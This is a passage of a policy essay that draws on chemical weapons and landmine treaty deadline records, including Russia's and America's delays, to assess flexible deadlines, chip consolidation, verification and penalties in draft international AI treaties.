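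These allegations have different implications for whether Russia's declaration was complete. Using tear gas or chloropicrin in battle would violate the convention but would not require a hidden stockpile, because both have lawful uses. The Novichok poisonings are strong evidence of an undeclared capability, because Novichok has no civilian use and Russia declared none. But they do not show whether Russia kept weapons on a military scale, since an assassination needs only a tiny amount and the convention allows states to make small quantities of nerve agent for research into protection.

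Russia denies the accusations. It maintains that it destroyed its entire stockpile by 2017 and never had a programme called Novichok. Russian doctors who treated Navalny in 2020 said they had found no poison, and the Kremlin called the American allegation about chloropicrin baseless. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and has asked the OPCW to send experts to investigate, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026). Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, says that Ukraine's backers are trying to hide such use, according to RIA Novosti's *Спонсоры Киева пытаются скрыть преступления, заявил постпред России в ОЗХО* (2026).

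The Conference has not suspended Russia's rights, although it suspended Syria's, but members have kept Russia off the Executive Council. In November 2026, Russia received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, failing to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026).

Koplow and Walker both thought Russia had acted in good faith, but they wrote before Salisbury and about the declared stockpile. Their explanation for the delay in destroying it still holds, since a shortage of money and late construction account for the delay whether or not Russia was hiding something else. Any member that suspects another of hiding weapons can demand a challenge inspection of a site it chooses, and the Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Koplow notes that no member had requested one by 2013. Britain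 did not request one in Russia after Salisbury either.

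## What the case implies for deadlines in an AI treaty

The chemical weapons record suggests an argument for flexible deadlines in an AI treaty. It has four premises:

1. States that are trying to comply can still miss a fixed date.
2. The CWC survived because its members met lateness with plans they could monitor.
3. The main tasks in an AI treaty, such as finding and gathering up AI chips or building tools to check how states use them, are as hard to schedule as destroying nerve agent.
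4. A delay would do no more harm under an AI treaty than it did under the CWC.

The Russian and American cases are good evidence that honest states can miss a deadline. The other premises have weaker support, and the claim about harm has the weakest.

Koplow comes close to this argument in discussing disarmament treaties in general. He wants them to press states to destroy banned weapons as soon as practicable, but not to "demand the impossible" again or put the whole treaty at risk over an unavoidable delay. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the OPCW as one of five precedents for AI agreements and concludes that such agreements will need strong verification and must adapt quickly to new technology. Its summary of the OPCW gives Syria as the example of non-compliance and leaves out the missed deadlines.

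### Deadlines in other disarmament treaties

Many arms control treaties avoid the problem of lateness. Koplow notes that some set no timetable for destroying weapons, and others set one so gradual that states have easily kept to it. Treaties with firm dates have had mixed results.

| Treaty and task | Deadline | Extensions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention: destroy weapons | 9 months | None | No state reported difficulty, but the Soviet Union secretly kept its weapons |
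| INF Treaty: eliminate missiles | 3 years | None | Both sides finished on time in 1991 |
| Landmine convention: destroy stockpiles | 4 years | None | Belarus, Greece, Turkey and Ukraine were late |
| Landmine convention: clear mined land | 10 years | Up to 10 years each, renewable | Many members have needed extensions, some more than one |
| Cluster munitions convention: destroy stockpiles | 8 years | Up to 4 years each, renewable | Bulgaria and Peru needed extensions and finished in 2023 |

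The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best evidence that a short, fixed deadline can work. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years. But their task was easier than destroying nerve agent, because they could burn, crush or blow up the missiles using methods they already knew, and the treaty let them remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems first.

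The 1997 landmine convention also set a fixed deadline for members to destroy their stockpiles, and four missed it. Belarus and Ukraine had inherited millions of Soviet mines filled with a liquid explosive that gives off toxic fumes, so destroying them required special equipment. Turkey finished in 2011, three years late, and Belarus in 2017, nine years late. Other members pressed the late states for plans and completion dates but did not suspend them, and the convention survived.

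Two treaties have therefore survived missed destruction deadlines. This fits the claim that monitored plans kept the CWC together, but does not prove it. Most members of each treaty did not feel threatened by the delay, which could explain their patience just as well.

Ukraine's delay also shows how a missed destruction deadline can matter years later. When Ukraine, at war with Russia, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the landmine convention, it still had mines that it should have destroyed by 2010.

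Renewable extensions let a slow state stay in compliance, but they can also allow repeated delays. Britain finished clearing mines from the Falkland Islands in 2020, eleven years after its first deadline, and complied throughout because other members had approved two extensions. Cambodia's extensions moved its deadline from 2010 to 2020, and then to the end of 2025.

The Biological Weapons Convention had the shortest deadline and, on paper, the best record. Koplow points out that it had no verification and no authority to oversee destruction. The Soviet violation became known only through defectors. When a treaty has no inspectors, all its members can appear to have met the deadline because nobody is checking.

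### What the draft AI treaties require

Two related drafts show what an AI treaty's timetable might look like. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the other draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

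Both drafts ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The ban has no grace period, but members have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, register it and move it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. They must update the register at least every 90 days. Neither draft's article on consolidating chips allows an extension.

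Some of this work is easy to schedule. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks, because their size and power use make them hard to hide. Intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Moving the chips could take longer, because states might have to build new space for them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the construction time for the largest data centres at about two years. Few states would need one that big, since the drafts let large data centres stay where they are and smaller clusters need less room. But even a modest building would be hard to finish in 120 days. Russia had the same problem on a larger scale at Kizner, where its last destruction plant opened after the final extended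 deadline.

Verification tools are the hardest to schedule. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand tampering by a capable state. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and still expected development to take another two to five years. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips could then take another year or two. Engineers at Pueblo and Blue Grass faced a similar problem, because they had to make new technology work before they could destroy the weapons.

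The premise about scheduling therefore holds for verification tools, partly for moving chips, and only weakly for finding large data centres. It does not hold for the training ban, because a state can stop a training run at once.

The drafts set no deadline for developing the verification tools. If inspectors cannot confirm that a state is using its chips lawfully, the state must switch them off and let inspectors check that they stay off. Under the CWC, a state that missed its deadline paid for storage and inspection but gave up nothing it wanted to use. Idle AI chips would cost their owners money every day, so a state would have a reason to help finish the tools.

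### Extensions and penalties in the drafts

A state that expected to miss the 120-day deadline would have little time to get it changed. Under *A Tentative Draft*, an amendment that the treaty's Executive Council recommends takes effect if no member rejects it within 90 days. That leaves 30 days for the state to see that it will be late and for the Council to recommend an amendment. One hostile member could still block the amendment, as Iran could have blocked one to the CWC in 2011.

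The treaty's technical staff can also change "implementation methods" if a majority of the Council agrees, but the draft leaves unclear whether these include deadlines. The OPCW faced a similar difficulty when it considered using its own simplified procedure. In the version by Scher and colleagues, an amendment requires only consensus in an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The two governments could agree on an extension quickly, but either could block one.

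The penalties in *A Tentative Draft* are much harsher than anything the OPCW considered for Russia or the United States. A member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes. The draft allows these only as a last resort, against activities aimed at building superintelligence.

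The penalty article does not distinguish between honest delay and concealment. The Council could respond to late consolidation with monitoring alone, as the OPCW in effect did, but it could also confiscate the chips. A state that feared confiscation might hide its delay, which would make it much harder for other members to tell lateness from cheating.

### What a one-year delay would cost

The chemical weapons that the United States still had in 2012 were no more powerful in 2023, when it destroyed the last of them. Some leaked, which made them more dangerous to people nearby but no more useful to the Army. AI chips are different, because better software lets the same chips do more.

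In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Suppose a state consolidates 10,000 H100s a year late and keeps them running in the meantime. If the whole fall in cost came from better methods, those chips could do as much work at the end of that year as 130,000 could have done at the deadline.

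That figure is too high, because part of the fall comes from better chips, which a fixed stock does not include. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves an 8.7-fold gain, equivalent to about 87,000 chips.

The treaty would probably slow progress too, since both drafts restrict research into better training methods. If the restrictions halved the pace, the gain would be the square root of 8.7, or about threefold. The 10,000 chips would then be equivalent to about 30,000.

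The restrictions are unlikely to stop all progress, so the chips could still become more useful. *A Tentative Draft* does not restrict prompting, the way users word their requests to a model, and Scher and colleagues warn that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better.

Other estimates of the fall in price are smaller. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices only halved each year. The table applies the same discounts to each estimate.

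| Estimate | Yearly gain implied by prices | Without hardware gains | If the treaty also halves the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13× | 8.7× | 3.0× |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a model first reaches a score | 4.7× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5–10× | 3.4–6.7× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Zhu | 2.1× | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, whereas Zhu builds an index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. Roodman and Bye's method is more relevant here because a state trying to get the most from a limited stock of chips would choose the most efficient model. But they caution against reading their numbers as exact, and they suggest that companies charge a premium when a level of performance is new. Some of the fall in prices would then come from shrinking profit margins, which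 doesn't help a state that runs its own chips, so their average probably overstates the effect.

Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text as they reason. Even Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of tests. Leaving out tests that may have been in the models' training data shifts the index by two-thirds of the estimate.

These figures all measure the cost of running a finished model. For training, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. This estimate counts operations, so it doesn't need adjusting for hardware improvements. Sixteen H100s, the largest single cluster that the drafts leave unmonitored, would need about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After a year of progress at that rate, they could train an equally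 capable model in about eight months.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

AI chips usually last only a few years, so a delay as long as the American one would outlast them. Over a year or two, though, better methods could easily more than make up for wear on the chips. The example also assumes that the late state buys no new chips. If it bought some, its computing power would grow even faster.

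The claim that missing a deadline would do no more harm under an AI treaty than under the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore fails if the late state can keep using its chips. That state would gain something in every case in the table, whereas states gained nothing from the chemical weapons they were late to destroy.

### Which deadlines should be flexible

A delay in moving chips does much less harm if the chips are switched off and inspectors are watching them. The case for flexible deadlines is therefore strongest for moving chips that a state has already declared and shut down. It does not extend to the training ban or to the duty to admit inspectors. The CWC similarly banned the use of chemical weapons at once but allowed years for their destruction.

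Interim milestones should cover the most dangerous equipment first, whereas the CWC let states leave most of the work until the end. Scher and colleagues suggest an alternative to their single 120-day deadline, in which members would consolidate data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. They note that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Drafters could reduce that risk by requiring states to register all known clusters early and staging only the consolidation. A state that later found a small cluster could add it to the register without penalty if it reported it promptly.

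Extensions should depend on facts that inspectors can check, such as whether the chips are off and whether construction has started. Apparent good faith is a poor test, because Russia had a credible explanation for missing its destruction deadlines, yet later poisonings pointed to a chemical weapons capability it had never declared.

In 2006, the CWC's hard cap forced the Conference to set an American deadline that it knew was unrealistic. Renewable extensions would avoid that, but a ten-year extension like those in the landmine convention would be far too long for a stock of chips that could become several times more capable in one year. Extensions of a few weeks or months, each requiring a new vote, would be safer.

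A cap on extensions could still be useful if reaching it led to a practical step. For example, the state could then have to destroy its remaining chips under supervision or send them to another member's facility, as happened with Libya's last chemicals. Both AI drafts already require something similar of a state that withdraws, which has 12 months to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

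If chips are kept in inspected storage, a state could expel the inspectors and switch its chips back on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips could give other members too little time to react. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. A less drastic option is for the United States and China to install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters.

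Storage and switches would not help with chips that a state never declared. For those, *A Tentative Draft* relies on intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. A majority of the Council could order an inspection, and the state would have 24 hours to open the site. An AI treaty would also need governments willing to use challenge inspections, and CWC members have been reluctant to use theirs.
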